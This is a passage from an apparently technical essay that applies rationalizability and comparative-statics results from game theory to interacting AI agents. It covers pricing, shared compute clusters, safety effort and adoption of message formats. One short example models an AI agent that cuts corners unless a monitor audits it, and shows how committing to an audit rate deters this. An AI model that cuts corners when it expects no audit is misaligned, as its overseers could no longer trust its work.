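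The effects of these higher-order beliefs also shrink in more general games. Weinstein and Yildiz (2006), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, show that if response slopes never exceed some b below 1, an analyst who knows an agent's beliefs up to order k can predict its equilibrium choice to within bᵏ times the largest possible difference between its equilibrium choices.

For a pricing agent with a known cost, each further order of beliefs halves the remaining interval, so seven orders are enough to predict the price to within a cent. With a slope of 0.9 and the same D, the same precision would take 65 orders. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that the required number may be too high to be useful in practice, and nobody is likely to document 65 orders of an AI agent's beliefs.

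If D is 1, the width is 4 at a slope of 0.8, 9 at a slope of 0.9 and 99 at a slope of 0.99. A development race shows how the slope can get close to 1. Suppose a developer with speed x, facing a rival with speed y, has the payoff

10(x − y) − (x − y)² − cx − mx²

where c is its private cost, with the same range and belief set as before, and speeds can be anywhere from 0 to 50. The best response is (10 − c + 2y)/(2 + 2m), so the slope is 1/(1 + m). Higher costs reduce speed, so the analyst has to use −c as the parameter.

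If m is 1, the slope is one half, and a developer with a cost of 2 chooses a speed between 3.75 and 4.25. If m falls to 0.25, so that the cost of extra speed rises less steeply, the slope is 0.8 and the interval runs from 14.4 to 17.6. The beliefs about costs are the same, but the interval is more than six times as wide because each developer responds more strongly to its rival's expected speed, which increases the effect of differences in what they believe about each other.

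When the slope exceeds 1, higher-order beliefs matter more than lower-order ones. The formula no longer applies, and the bounds usually reach the edges of the permitted range. Weinstein and Yildiz note that a model that gets higher-order beliefs wrong can then make very different predictions from an accurate model.

With two agents, the rule still gives an upper limit on the width when best responses aren't straight lines. Here b is the steepest slope anywhere, and D is the most that a change of parameter belief can alter the rival's expected choice, with each rival type's choice held fixed. Weinstein and Yildiz show how to find a safe value of b from the payoffs. For each rival, they divide the largest cross-derivative between the agent's choice and the rival's by the smallest second derivative in the agent's own choice, ignoring signs, and then add up the results. For a pricing agent with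 one rival, this gives 1/2.

### More agents

The slope sums the effects of all the rivals, so it can rise quickly as agents join. Suppose each one-unit increase in a rival's price adds half a unit to an agent's sales, rather than a full unit. Each rival then adds 0.25 to the slope. With the same costs and beliefs as in the main example, the bounds for an agent with a cost of 2 are as follows.

| Agents | Response slope | Lowest price | Highest price | Width |
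|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 7.83 | 8.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

With five agents, the lower bound rises until it reaches the cap, as it did for three sellers with known costs, so the width is zero only because of the cap.

A demand formula with such strong effects isn't very plausible for pricing, because it implies that if all five sellers raised their prices by one unit, each would sell one unit *more*. In a market with linear demand and constant unit costs, the slope can't exceed one half, however many sellers there are, if a general price rise doesn't increase anyone's sales. New sellers then share the existing influence on an agent's sales rather than adding to it. An analyst should therefore check whether newcomers add to the total effect on each agent before assuming that a larger group is harder to bound.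 Newcomers may well add to it when agents adopt a common message format, since each new adopter makes the format more valuable to the others.

*Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) finds a similar threshold in a problem where a planner asks agents how much they value a public good, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each agent's benefit depends on its own value and, with weight γ, on each of the others' values. The planner sets payments so that each agent does best to report honestly if the others do. An agent's best report is then its own value plus γ times the total amount by which it expects the others to understate theirs.

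With I agents and no restriction on their beliefs, the reports left after k rounds can differ from the truth by up to (γ(I − 1))ᵏ, within the limits of the scale. If γ is 0.3 and there are four agents, this bound is 0.9ᵏ, so elimination eventually leaves only honest reports, although it takes 44 rounds to get within 0.01 of the truth. With a fifth agent the bound becomes 1.2ᵏ, and elimination never rules out any report. Bergemann and Morris also prove that no other mechanism can guarantee the planner's intended outcome once γ(I − 1) exceeds 1. The reports are substitutes, since an agent reports less when it expects others to report more, but the threshold still depends on the strength of each effect multiplied by the number of other agents.

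### A single belief can leave a wide interval

Van Sloun remarks that in both of the paper's examples, a single parameter belief leaves each agent with a single choice. This happens because the response slopes in the examples are below 1, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In the message-format game, the agents know each other's objectives exactly, so D is 0, but "neither adopts" and "both adopt" are still equilibria. An interval can therefore be wide because agents disagree about one another's parameters or because they face a coordination problem. Narrowing the belief set helps only with disagreement.

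Mathevet (2012), in *Beliefs and rationalizability in games with complementarities*, derives an explicit upper limit on the size of the rationalizable set. The limit covers coordination problems such as the paper's investment example, in which two players each decide whether to invest. An investor earns θ if both invest and θ − 1 if it invests alone, and each player sees only a private signal of θ. A player invests if its signal is above some cut-off, and the limit applies to how far apart the rationalizable cut-offs can be. In one numerical version it is about 0.4.

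Mathevet's limit widens when the players' actions are stronger complements, as in the width rule. The limit narrows if players respond strongly to their own information, or if a player whose signal rises expects the others' signals to rise about as much. If each player expects the others' signals to rise at least as much as its own, only one strategy survives for each player.

Here, unlike in Mathevet, the interval widens when agents respond more strongly to their own parameters, because D increases as a rival whose cost is unknown becomes harder to predict. The rules differ because Mathevet assumes that the analyst knows how each player's beliefs depend on its signal, while van Sloun allows any beliefs within a set. A full description of beliefs can therefore produce a narrower bound, but the bound may be wrong if the description is wrong.

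### What the other assumptions contribute

If best responses exist, increasing differences and the extreme parameter beliefs are enough to establish the ends of the interval. The best response need not be unique, because the analyst can use the highest one for the upper end and the lowest one for the lower end. By Topkis's theorem, neither falls when the forecast rises. The procedure therefore also works for agents that set prices in whole cents, even though such agents are sometimes indifferent between two neighbouring prices.

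The continuity assumption matters only for the points between the ends of the interval. Van Sloun proves that the interval has no gaps by mixing two parameter beliefs, so the belief set must also be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of two of its members. The set in the main pricing example is convex because mixing two ways of dividing the weight between the halves of the cost range gives another such division.

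Suppose instead that the analyst allows only two beliefs: the rival's cost is spread evenly between 0 and 2, or evenly between 2 and 4. The highest and lowest beliefs are the same as before, so the ends of the overall range don't change. In the main example, an agent with a cost of 2 charges between 11.5 and 12 under the lower belief and between 12 and 12.5 under the higher one, so the two ranges meet at 12.

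With the weaker rivalry in the first row of the table above, the ranges are 7.83 to 7.92 and 8.08 to 8.17, and no allowed belief justifies a price of 8. An analyst who only wants to know how high or low prices might go can ignore the gap. But without convexity, a price inside the interval isn't necessarily one that a reasoning agent might charge.

### Uncertain forecasts and several dimensions

Van Sloun's agents expect one definite choice from each type of rival. *Expectational coordination in simple economic contexts* (Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni, 2009) examines how much this kind of restriction matters in economies where objectives are known and there are so many agents that none can affect the overall outcome alone. It compares the outcomes that survive when all agents share one definite forecast, when each can have its own definite forecast, and when forecasts can be probability distributions.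 Each case allows at least as many outcomes as the one before.

With complements, the least and greatest equilibria are the smallest and largest outcomes in all three sets, so the bounds are identical. If there is only one equilibrium, it is the only outcome in each set. Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni note that the three sets can differ greatly in other kinds of games.

We have seen that, with private parameters, uncertain forecasts don't change the bounds for two agents. The same is true for three or more agents if the opponents' parameters are independent. Even if an agent thinks its opponents coordinate their choices, no opponent can go above that opponent's highest remaining choice, so by increasing differences no such forecast can justify a choice above the agent's upper bound.

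Van Sloun describes the restriction to one choice and one parameter per agent as a limitation and leaves the general case for future work. The induction does extend to the ends of the interval if the analyst strengthens two conditions. Each agent's own choices must reinforce one another, so that it has a highest and a lowest best response, and the highest parameter belief must dominate the others jointly rather than one parameter at a time.

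If an analyst ranks beliefs about a seller's computing costs and labour costs separately, they will miss any correlation between the two and could set the upper bound too low. The same error can occur when an analyst considers correlated opponents one at a time.

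## Bounds when agents back off as others do more

An agent may do less when it expects the others to do more. If several agents share a computing cluster, each agent's jobs slow down everyone else's, so an agent gains less from submitting jobs when it expects the others to submit many. Likewise, a developer may do less safety work if it can use other developers' work. These choices are strategic substitutes, so the highest choice an agent can justify is its best response to the *lowest* forecast of what the others will do.

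The removal procedure still works, but in each round the analyst computes an agent's new upper bound from the others' lower bounds, and its new lower bound from their upper bounds. For the upper bound, the earlier dominance argument applies at the others' lowest remaining choices. An agent gains most from exceeding its greatest best response to those choices when the others do least, and even then the gain is negative.

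### Two agents on a shared cluster

In van Sloun's Cournot example, two firms choose how much to produce. Each firm's profit per unit is a constant minus θ times total output, where θ is the firm's private belief about how steeply the price falls. This is a slightly awkward example of a private parameter because both firms sell in the same market. If their values of θ differ, at least one is wrong, and each firm might want to revise its own after learning the other's. The formula better fits two AI agents sharing a cluster, because delay can harm one agent's work more than the other's.

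Suppose each job is worth 12 minus θ times the total number of jobs, counted in hundreds. Each agent's θ is between 1 and 2, and neither agent can send more than 6. An agent that sends q and expects r from the other has an expected payoff of q × (12 − θ(q + r)), which is highest at

q = 6/θ − r/2

The term 6/θ is the agent's stand-alone choice, the number of jobs it would send if it had the cluster to itself. The belief set has the same form as in the pricing example, with some weight spread evenly over values of θ from 1 to 1.5 and the rest spread evenly from 1.5 to 2. Agents that suffer more from delay send fewer jobs, so the highest forecast of the other agent's jobs uses the *lowest* belief about θ. The average stand-alone choice under that belief is

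2 × ∫ 6/θ dθ from 1 to 1.5 = 12 ln(1.5) = 4.87

Under the highest belief it is 12 ln(4/3) = 3.45.

In the first round, the other agent might send anything from 0 to 6, so an agent sends between 6/θ − 3 and 6/θ. In the second round, it therefore expects between 3.45 − 3 = 0.45 and 4.87 from the other agent. The table shows the results for an agent with θ = 1.5.

| Round | Lowest expected from the other | Highest expected from the other | Lowest choice left | Highest choice left | Width |
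|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 4.87 | 1.57 | 3.77 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 4.64 | 1.68 | 3.49 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 4.36 | 1.82 | 3.43 | 1.61 |
| Limit | 1.36 | 4.19 | 1.91 | 3.32 | 1.41 |

The cap of 6 affects the lower end in odd rounds and the upper end in even rounds, because each end depends on the opposite end in the previous round. The cap's effect halves each round.

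To find the limit directly, write the lowest choice as 6/θ − x and the highest as 6/θ − y. Each deduction is half of what the agent expects from the other, so

x = (4.87 − y)/2 and y = (3.45 − x)/2

The solution is x = 2.09 and y = 0.68, which gives the interval from 1.91 to 3.32. The earlier width rule gives the same width when we use the absolute value of the response slope, which is one half.

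An outside analyst who doesn't know θ can say only that each agent sends between 0.91 and 5.32, which is most of the permitted range. The cluster's operator probably cares more about the total. When both agents have a θ of 1.5, they could send 6.64 between them if each underestimates the other, or as little as 3.81 if each overestimates the other.

Van Sloun states the main theorem for increasing differences and works out the crossed rounds separately in the example. With two agents, the theorem also covers this game if the analyst reverses the order of one agent's choices and of the other agent's parameter. An analyst working by hand can easily get the parameter beliefs the wrong way round. If the private parameter were the value of a job instead of the harm from delay, the highest forecast would need the highest parameter belief.

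### Why a third agent can stop the narrowing

Suppose three agents share the cluster and all know that θ is 1.5 for each of them. The best response is now 4 minus half of what the other two send together. An agent sends 4 if it expects nothing from the others, and 0 if it expects 4 from each of them. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 4 after one round and never narrows further, even though the only equilibrium is for each agent to send 2. It stops narrowing because each of the two rivals adds one half to the size of the response slope, which brings it to 1.

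Bernheim found the same thing in Cournot games with linear demand and constant unit costs. With two firms, only the equilibrium output is rationalizable, but with three or more, every output from zero to the monopoly output is. Bernheim notes that only extreme and perhaps improbable conjectures justify the extreme outputs. But assuming that agents reason well does not rule those conjectures out.

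Private parameters don't restore much precision to the bounds. With three agents and the earlier belief set, an agent with θ = 1.5 could again send anything from 0 to 4. An agent with θ = 1 would send at least 1.13, because it expects at most 4.87 from each of the others.

The same problem could affect safety work. Suppose each extra unit of effort benefits every developer by 12 minus the total effort so far, and by nothing once the total reaches 12. The developer that provides the unit also loses an amount equal to its own effort so far. Its best response is half the amount by which the others' total falls short of 12. Two developers who know all this must each provide 4. With three, the equilibrium is 3 each, but any effort from 0 to 6 survives. All three might do nothing, each confident that the other two will provide 6 each.

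If costs of effort rose more steeply, each developer would respond less to the others, which would make the bounds more useful. If costs rose four times as fast, each rival would contribute only 0.2 to the slope, and the bounds would still meet if there were five developers.

### Ends that are not equilibria

In a two-agent game of substitutes with known objectives, the highest surviving choice for one agent and the lowest for the other form an equilibrium. With three or more agents, there may be no equilibrium in which agents make these extreme choices. On the three-agent cluster, sending 4 jobs is a best response only if the others send nothing. If all three send 4, each job is worth 12 − 1.5 × 12 = −6, and each agent would have done better by sending nothing.

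The interval is therefore looser than a bound of the same width for complements. With complements, assuming that the agents reach an equilibrium can't tighten the bounds, because both ends are equilibria. Here, the same assumption would narrow the interval [0, 4] to a single choice.

In the large economies that Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni (2007) study in *Expectational coordination in a class of economic models*, reasoning leads everyone to the equilibrium if choices are complements and the equilibrium is unique. If choices are substitutes, there must also be no two-step cycle, in which expecting one total leads agents to produce a second, and expecting the second leads them to produce the first. The three-agent cluster has such a cycle, since every agent sends 4 if it expects the others to send nothing, and nothing if it expects them to send 4. Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni use these cycles to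 locate the point-rationalizable outcomes when more than one survives this reasoning.

An analyst can check for this problem with a single calculation. Roy and Sabarwal (2012), in *Characterizing stability properties in games with strategic substitutes*, show that the bounds meet if and only if repeated best responses, starting from everyone's lowest choice, converge. For two agents with a known θ of 1.5, the sequence 0, 4, 2, 3, 2.5, 2.75, ... converges to about 2.67. For three agents, it alternates between 0 and 4 and never converges.

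Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games*, give a strong reason not to assume equilibrium and ignore the wide interval. They consider Cournot games with many firms and suppose that the analyst knows which equilibrium strategy the firms follow. The firms know the exact payoffs, know that the others know them, and so on up to some very high but finite order. Beyond that order, they share only the knowledge that payoffs lie within a tiny margin of the true ones. Even then, the analyst can't rule out any output up to the monopoly level. Nobody can document AI agents' beliefs about one another to such an order, so the equilibrium prediction of 2 is much less secure than it looks.

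Other facts about how the agents adjust might still justify a narrower prediction. *The relationship between stability and uniqueness* traces the restrictive stability condition for substitutes to the assumption that everyone adjusts at once. If the three agents on the cluster start at 0 and best respond in turn, they send 4, 2 and 1 in the first cycle, then 2.5, 2.25 and 1.63, and each approaches 2. But an analyst would need to know that the agents observe one another and take turns, and reasoning alone doesn't guarantee either.

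### Fixed and growing resources

More agents needn't make the bounds useless if the shared resource grows with them. *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games* (Börgers and Janssen, 1995) studies markets in which the number of buyers rises in proportion to the number of firms, and each firm's unit costs rise with its output. In large enough markets, the bounds meet if and only if the cobweb process converges from every starting point. In this process, firms repeatedly choose their output as if the last period's price would continue.

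For example, suppose that agents run their most useful jobs first, so that sending q jobs reduces an agent's payoff by q². Each job is otherwise worth 12 minus 1.5 times the total number of jobs sent by all agents. On a cluster of fixed size, each rival adds 0.3 to the response slope, so the bounds meet for up to four agents but not for five. If the cluster grows in proportion to the number of agents, so that only the average load matters, the slope stays below 0.75 and the bounds meet for any number of agents.

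An operator that can't expand the cluster can impose a lower cap instead. If the three agents with a θ of 1.5 can each send at most 2.5, each expects at most 5 from the other two and therefore sends at least 1.5. The interval shrinks from 0–4 to 1.5–2.5, and the cap raises the lower bound because the agents' actions are substitutes.

### When some agents follow and others back off

*Rationalizability and learning in games with strategic heterogeneity* (Barthel and Hoffmann, 2017) shows that upper and lower bounds still exist when a game combines complements and substitutes, so that some players respond to higher choices by raising their own and others by lowering theirs. For a player that backs off, the analyst computes the upper bound from the other players' lower bounds and the lower bound from their upper bounds. For the remaining players, the analyst computes each bound from the others'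 bounds of the same kind.

In one example, a producer chooses a quantity q and a seller of a similar product chooses a price p. The best responses are q = 25 + p/3 and p = 42 − q/4, so the producer increases output when the seller's price rises, but the seller lowers its price when output rises. Reversing the ordering of one player's actions doesn't help, because it changes the direction of both responses and still leaves one increasing and the other decreasing.

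The crossed procedure works. It starts with quantities between 0 and 168 and prices between 0 and 429. After four rounds, quantities are between 35.75 and 36.92 and prices are between 32.77 and 35.75. Both intervals eventually shrink to the equilibrium, a quantity of 36 and a price of 33.

The bounds are much less useful in a game of crime and inspection. Suppose an AI agent gains 1 by cutting corners but loses 4 if a monitor audits it, for a net loss of 3. Auditing lowers the monitor's payoff by 1, and catching the agent raises it by 2. In the only equilibrium, the agent cuts corners half the time and the monitor audits a quarter of the time, but the bounds on both run from never to always. If the monitor never audits, the agent does best to cut corners. Auditing then becomes worthwhile, so the agent does best to stop, and auditing is no longer worthwhile. Each choice is a best response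 to some choice by the other player, so the procedure removes nothing. An overseer that wants a guarantee has to change the payoffs or commit to an audit rate in advance. If it commits to auditing more than a quarter of the time, the agent does best never to cut corners.

An agent may also treat some of the others as complements and the rest as substitutes. Suppose two teams of agents compete for the same customers, and each agent's effort is worth more when its teammates work hard and less when the other team does. Reversing the order of efforts for one whole team turns this into a game of complements. The upper and lower bounds are then equilibria again, each with one team at its highest efforts and the other at its lowest. Barthel and Hoffmann use reversals like this more generally, to make each player respond to all the others in the same direction.

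If no set of reversals achieves that, the analyst can still find bounds by choosing, for each pair of agents, which end of the rival's remaining range to use, provided that each agent chooses a single number. An agent's upper bound is its best response when its complements are at their highest remaining choices and its substitutes are at their lowest. Its lower bound uses the opposite ends. This works because a higher choice by any given rival shifts the agent's gain from choosing higher in a consistent direction, even if that direction differs between rivals.

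The shortcut fails if the direction of an agent's response depends on how much a rival does. In the development race for a single prize, for example, an agent speeds up as its rival gets faster, but only up to a point, after which it slows down. The most extreme best response may then be to a rival choice in the middle of the range, so the analyst has to search the whole range in every round. Weinstein and Yildiz describe a large class of games in which this search is manageable. In these games, each agent chooses a number from a closed interval, and its payoff is continuous and strictly concave in that number. Every rationalizable choice is then a best response to some definite forecast of what the others will do, so the analyst can ignore uncertain forecasts, and the choices left after each round still form an interval.

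## How the bounds move when objectives or information change

Anyone considering a tax, a subsidy or a disclosure rule for AI agents needs to know whether it would raise or lower the agents' choices. In games of complements, the bounds can show this even when nobody can predict the choices themselves. If a change gives every agent more reason to choose a higher action, neither bound falls.

### Changes that everyone knows about

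Let τ be a number that all the agents know, such as the size of a subsidy. If each agent's payoff has increasing differences in its own choice and τ, then the greatest and least equilibria, and therefore both bounds, never fall as τ rises (Milgrom and Roberts, Theorem 6).

For the proof, let B(x, τ) be the combination of everyone's greatest best responses to the combination x. By Topkis's monotonicity theorem, B never falls when x or τ rises. By Tarski's theorem, B then has a largest fixed point, which is the join of all the combinations x for which

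B(x, τ) ≥ x

Every equilibrium satisfies this inequality, because an equilibrium choice is a best response and so can't exceed the greatest one. The largest fixed point is an equilibrium, so it is the greatest equilibrium. When τ rises, B doesn't fall, so every x that satisfied the inequality still does. The set of such x may gain members but can't lose any, so its join can't fall. The least equilibrium is the meet of all the combinations that are at least as high as the least best responses to them. A higher τ can only remove members from this set, so the meet can't fall either.

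For two pricing agents that both have a known cost c and charge the same price x, the inequality is 5 + c/2 + x/2 ≥ x, or x ≤ 10 + c. If both costs rise from 2 to 3, the highest price that satisfies the inequality rises from 12 to 13, and the equilibrium price rises with it.

The bounds can jump as objectives change. In the message-format game, an agent loses 1 if it adopts alone and gains 2 if both adopt. A subsidy of 0.9 for adopting moves neither bound, because an agent that adopts alone still loses 0.1. With a subsidy of 1.1, it gains 0.1 instead, and the lower bound jumps from "neither adopts" to "both adopt".

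### Changes in costs and demand

Van Sloun's theorem implies that neither of an agent's bounds falls when its own private parameter rises. If a pricing agent's cost rises from 2 to 3, its interval moves from 11.5–12.5 to 12–13. Its rival's interval doesn't change, because the rival doesn't see the increase and had already allowed for every possible cost. If both costs were known, the same increase would raise the agent's equilibrium price from 12 to 12.67 and its rival's from 12 to 12.33, because each would respond to the other's price.

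A change in demand that both agents know about has a larger effect. Suppose each seller's sales equal 10 minus its own price plus its rival's, and the 10 rises to 11. Each agent charges 0.5 more for any given rival price. Because it expects its rival to do the same, it adds another 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. These increases sum to 1, so both ends of the interval rise by 1.

If costs can be as high as 6 instead of 4, the interval for an agent with a cost of 2 becomes 11.75 to 13.25. The upper end rises because the rival's expected cost can now be as high as 4.5. The lower end rises only because the lowest belief in van Sloun's belief set spreads the rival's cost evenly over the lower half of the range, which now runs from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 2. If every distribution were allowed, the lowest belief would still be that the rival certainly has no costs, and the interval would change from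 11–13 to 11–14. So learning that costs might be higher doesn't by itself justify a higher lower bound.

### Which news matters

Van Sloun points out that new information does not change the rationalizable choices if it leaves the highest and lowest beliefs in the set unchanged. In the pricing example, each belief gives some weight to the upper half of the cost range. For an agent with a cost of 2, the upper bound is 11.5 plus the largest weight allowed, and the lower bound is 11.5 plus the smallest. An audit that ruled out every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would change neither bound. An audit that ruled out only weights above 0.9 would lower the upper bound by 0.1.

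Suppose one or both agents learn that the weight is at most one half, so the rival's expected cost is at most 2. The effect on the upper bounds depends on who learns this and who knows that they learned it. The table assumes both agents have a cost of 2.

| Who learns it | Upper bound for the learner | Upper bound for the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| One agent, in secret | 12.25 | 12.5 |
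| One agent, and both know this | 12.17 | 12.33 |
| Both agents, and both know this | 12 | 12 |

To get the third row, write the highest prices as A + c/2 for the learner and B + c/2 for the other agent. Then

A = (10 + B + 1)/2 and B = (10 + A + 1.5)/2

The solution is A = 11.17 and B = 11.33. The other agent's upper bound falls even though it has learned nothing about the learner's cost, because it now expects the learner to charge less. In the secret case, van Sloun's assumption that the belief sets are common knowledge no longer holds, but the calculation is still simple. The other agent reasons as before, so B stays at 11.5.

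A regulator that wants to limit prices should therefore publish such a finding rather than send it to the agents separately. If each agent learned it in secret, both upper bounds would fall to 12.25, whereas publishing it lowers them by twice as much.

The induction used to prove van Sloun's theorem also covers changes to the belief sets. If every agent's highest and lowest beliefs both rise, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, neither end of any agent's interval can fall.

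Kunimoto and Yamashita show that a change in one agent's beliefs raises its greatest and least equilibrium choices in *every* supermodular game exactly when the change satisfies a condition called common certainty of optimism. This condition requires the agent to become more optimistic about the state of the world, more optimistic that everyone else is optimistic about it, and so on at every level. They construct a single game in which the agent's choices fail to rise whenever the condition fails.

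For example, a pricing agent that raises its estimate of its rival's cost by 1 charges 0.25 more if its other beliefs stay the same. If it also decides that the rival's estimate of the agent's own cost has fallen by 1, it charges only 0.125 more. The condition fails, but the price still rises because the response slope is one half. With a slope above 1, the second effect would be larger than the first. Raising the ends of commonly known belief sets avoids this problem because the extreme forecasts then rise at every level.

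### What rising bounds leave open

An agent's actual choice can fall even when both of its bounds rise. Suppose an agent with a cost of 2 holds the highest allowed beliefs at every level and charges 12.5. Demand then rises by 0.5, which moves the agent's interval from 11.5–12.5 to 12–13, but the agent switches to the lowest allowed beliefs and charges 12. A fall is impossible only if the new lower bound is at least as high as the old upper bound. A rise in demand of 1 would be just enough, because it would move the interval to 12.5–13.5.

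Equilibria between the bounds can also move in the opposite direction to a change in incentives. The message-format game has a third equilibrium in which each agent adopts with probability 1/3. Each is then indifferent between adopting and not adopting, since adopting earns −1 + 3 × 1/3 = 0. A subsidy of 0.5 for adopting lowers this equilibrium probability to 1/6, since −1 + 0.5 + 3 × 1/6 = 0.

*Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2026) uses a comparison called the weak set order that allows for such cases. Set B is weakly higher than set A if every member of A has a member of B at or above it, and every member of B has a member of A at or below it. The subsidy changes the adoption probabilities in the three equilibria from 0, 1/3 and 1 to 0, 1/6 and 1. The new set is weakly higher because 1/3 has 1 above it in the new set and 1/6 has 0 below it in the old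 one. The stricter order in Topkis's theorem doesn't hold, because it would also require the new set to contain the higher of 1/3 and 1/6, which is 1/3.

Che and colleagues prove that the whole set of equilibria, including those in which agents randomise, moves up in this weak sense when incentives to choose high actions get stronger. The result doesn't require continuous payoffs, and a one-sided version of its conditions covers markets in which the cheapest seller gets every buyer. They prove a similar result for trembling-hand perfect equilibria, which are limits of equilibria in which every agent makes each possible choice with at least a small probability. This second result may suit language-model agents, whose random sampling can occasionally produce almost any action.

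The weak order gives no prediction for agents that start from a particular equilibrium. Sabarwal (2025) provides one in *Order nearest comparative statics of equilibria*. Under fairly weak conditions, after an upward shift, each old equilibrium has a unique nearest new equilibrium at or above it, and each new equilibrium has a unique nearest old one at or below it. If the two agents were each adopting with probability 1/3 before the subsidy, the nearest higher equilibrium is for both to adopt. This prediction is more natural than a fall to 1/6, because at the old probabilities the subsidy makes adopting strictly better for both.

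Nearest comparisons can show effects that do not appear in the bounds. In the six-agent network from *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, an agent adopts if more than 60% of the agents it deals with have adopted. If a subsidy lowers this threshold to 40%, the bounds are still "nobody" and "everybody". But if agents 2, 3, 4 and 5 had already adopted, agent 6 now joins them because half of its partners have adopted, and agent 1 follows, so the nearest higher equilibrium is "everybody". If nobody had adopted, the subsidy would have no effect.

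The subsidy also creates two new equilibria, one in which only agents 4 and 5 adopt and one in which only agents 1 and 6 do. Both have fewer adopters than the old middle equilibrium, so an analyst who only compared the lists of equilibria before and after might conclude that the subsidy could backfire. To predict a rise in adoption, the analyst has to assume that agents adjust upwards from their earlier choices, and Sabarwal cites Echenique's argument that they do.

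### When a little private noise selects one outcome

Private information can also narrow the interval, sometimes to a single outcome. In the investment game that Mathevet uses, an investor earns θ if both players invest and θ − 1 if it invests alone. If both players knew that θ was 0.7, "both invest" and "neither invests" would be equilibria.

Now suppose that each player sees θ with a small private error, and thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. A player whose signal is well above 1 invests whatever the other does. A player with a signal just below 1 therefore expects the other to invest about half the time, so its expected gain from investing is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and it invests too. The same reasoning applies to successively lower signals, down to 1/2, where the expected gain is zero. Starting from signals below 0, where a player never gains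 by investing, similar reasoning rules out investing at any signal below 1/2. Each player therefore invests if its signal is above 1/2 and not if it is below.

Carlsson and van Damme introduced games with this kind of noise, called global games, in 1993. With two players and two actions, the noise selects the risk-dominant action, which is the best response to a rival that is equally likely to take either action. In the stag hunt, hunting the stag against such a rival earns 2.5 on average and hunting the hare earns 3, so both hunters would hunt the hare. In the message-format game, adopting earns 0.5 and not adopting earns 0, so both agents would adopt. The argument requires payoffs to vary enough that each action is sometimes best whatever the other player does.

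Mathevet explains the narrowing by how strongly a player's beliefs respond to its own signal. In the investment game, suppose the highest and lowest rationalizable cut-offs are v apart. When both players use the same one of these cut-offs, a player whose signal equals it must be indifferent between investing and not investing. At the higher cut-off, that player's estimate of θ is higher by at least some amount σ₁(v), and its estimate of the chance that the other invests is lower by at most some amount σ₂(v). These changes must cancel, so v can't be so large that σ₁(v) exceeds σ₂(v).

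In Mathevet's numerical version, σ₁(v) is about 0.99v and σ₂(v) is at most about 0.4, which gives the earlier limit of about 0.4. This limit is looser than necessary, because solving the indifference condition directly gives only one cut-off, 1/2. But it needs no rounds of elimination, and it works when the players' beliefs don't come from a common prior or when agents process information badly. Mathevet finds that players who give too little weight to new signals tend to have wider rationalizable sets.

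A second theorem, from Mathevet, gives a minimum distance by which the rationalizable strategies move when all players become more optimistic. In an example from Izmalkov and Yildiz, optimism is the probability q that a player assigns to the other's signal being higher than its own. A player whose signal is at the cut-off s expects to gain about s − 1 + q from investing, so the cut-off is 1 − q. If both players' q rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and both invest more often. The theorem's minimum here is exactly this fall of 0.1. If one player's optimism rises by less, the minimum depends on the smaller rise. The minimum is also smaller if optimism is fragile, meaning that a slightly worse signal would return a player to its old outlook.

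Veiel (2024) showed that in two-player games with more than two actions, vanishing noise doesn't always select one outcome. Selection can fail when there is a better-response cycle, in which the players take turns switching to a better action and eventually return to where they started. The step-by-step reasoning that worked in the investment game can then go round the cycle instead of settling on one outcome. For games of complements with single-peaked payoffs, Veiel also proved that noise selects one outcome exactly when certain sets of actions contain no risk-dominant cycle.

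*Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (Golden, 2026) identifies payoffs that rule out these cycles. A payoff table has rank one if each entry is a number for the agent's own action multiplied by a number for the other agent's action. In the message-format game, for example, the first number is 1 for adopting and 0 for not adopting, and the second is 2 if the other agent adopts and −1 if it doesn't. The other agent's action can magnify the payoff differences between an agent's own actions or reverse their ranking, but it can't reorder them in any other way. Golden proves that two-player games of complements with rank-one payoffs have no better-response cycles, however many actions there are. If the payoffs are also single-peaked, Veiel's theorem implies that a single outcome survives.

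The restriction to rank one matters, because Golden constructs a six-step cycle in a game of complements with three actions per player and rank-two payoffs. Small errors in measuring payoffs needn't undo the result, because any game close enough to a rank-one game in which no agent is ever indifferent is also free of cycles. Golden gives an explicit margin for this. The pricing agents' profits have rank two, but this doesn't matter when costs are known, because there is only one equilibrium to select.

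The effect of noise also depends on whether players know how poor their information is. In Ui (2023), information known to be poor makes more players choose the best response to a uniform belief about the others' actions, while information of ambiguous quality makes more of them choose an action with a constant payoff. In the message-format game, poor information therefore favours adopting, and ambiguous quality favours not adopting.

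Van Sloun's bounds can't use this kind of selection, because an agent's belief set in that model doesn't depend on its own parameter. The reasoning in the investment game works only because a player whose signal is near the cut-off thinks the other player's signal is near it too. Applying that reasoning to AI agents means assuming this link between each agent's information and its beliefs. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of coordination among language-model agents, treats global games as a useful reference point but notes that the theory doesn't establish that such agents form beliefs this way. Until someone tests this for the agents in question, it is safer to keep the wider interval.

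### Which bound is the harmful one

Whether a rise in the bounds helps an agent depends on how the others' choices affect its payoff. Milgrom and Roberts's welfare theorem (Theorem 7) compares two equilibria, y and z, where y is at least as high as z. If an agent's payoff from its *lowest* choice rises with the others' choices, the agent does at least as well in y. By increasing differences, its payoff from every other choice then rises with theirs too, so making its z choice against the others' y choices would give it at least its payoff in z. Its y choice is a best response to those same choices, so it does at least as well again. If instead its payoff from its *highest* choice falls as the others choose higher, it does at least as well in z.

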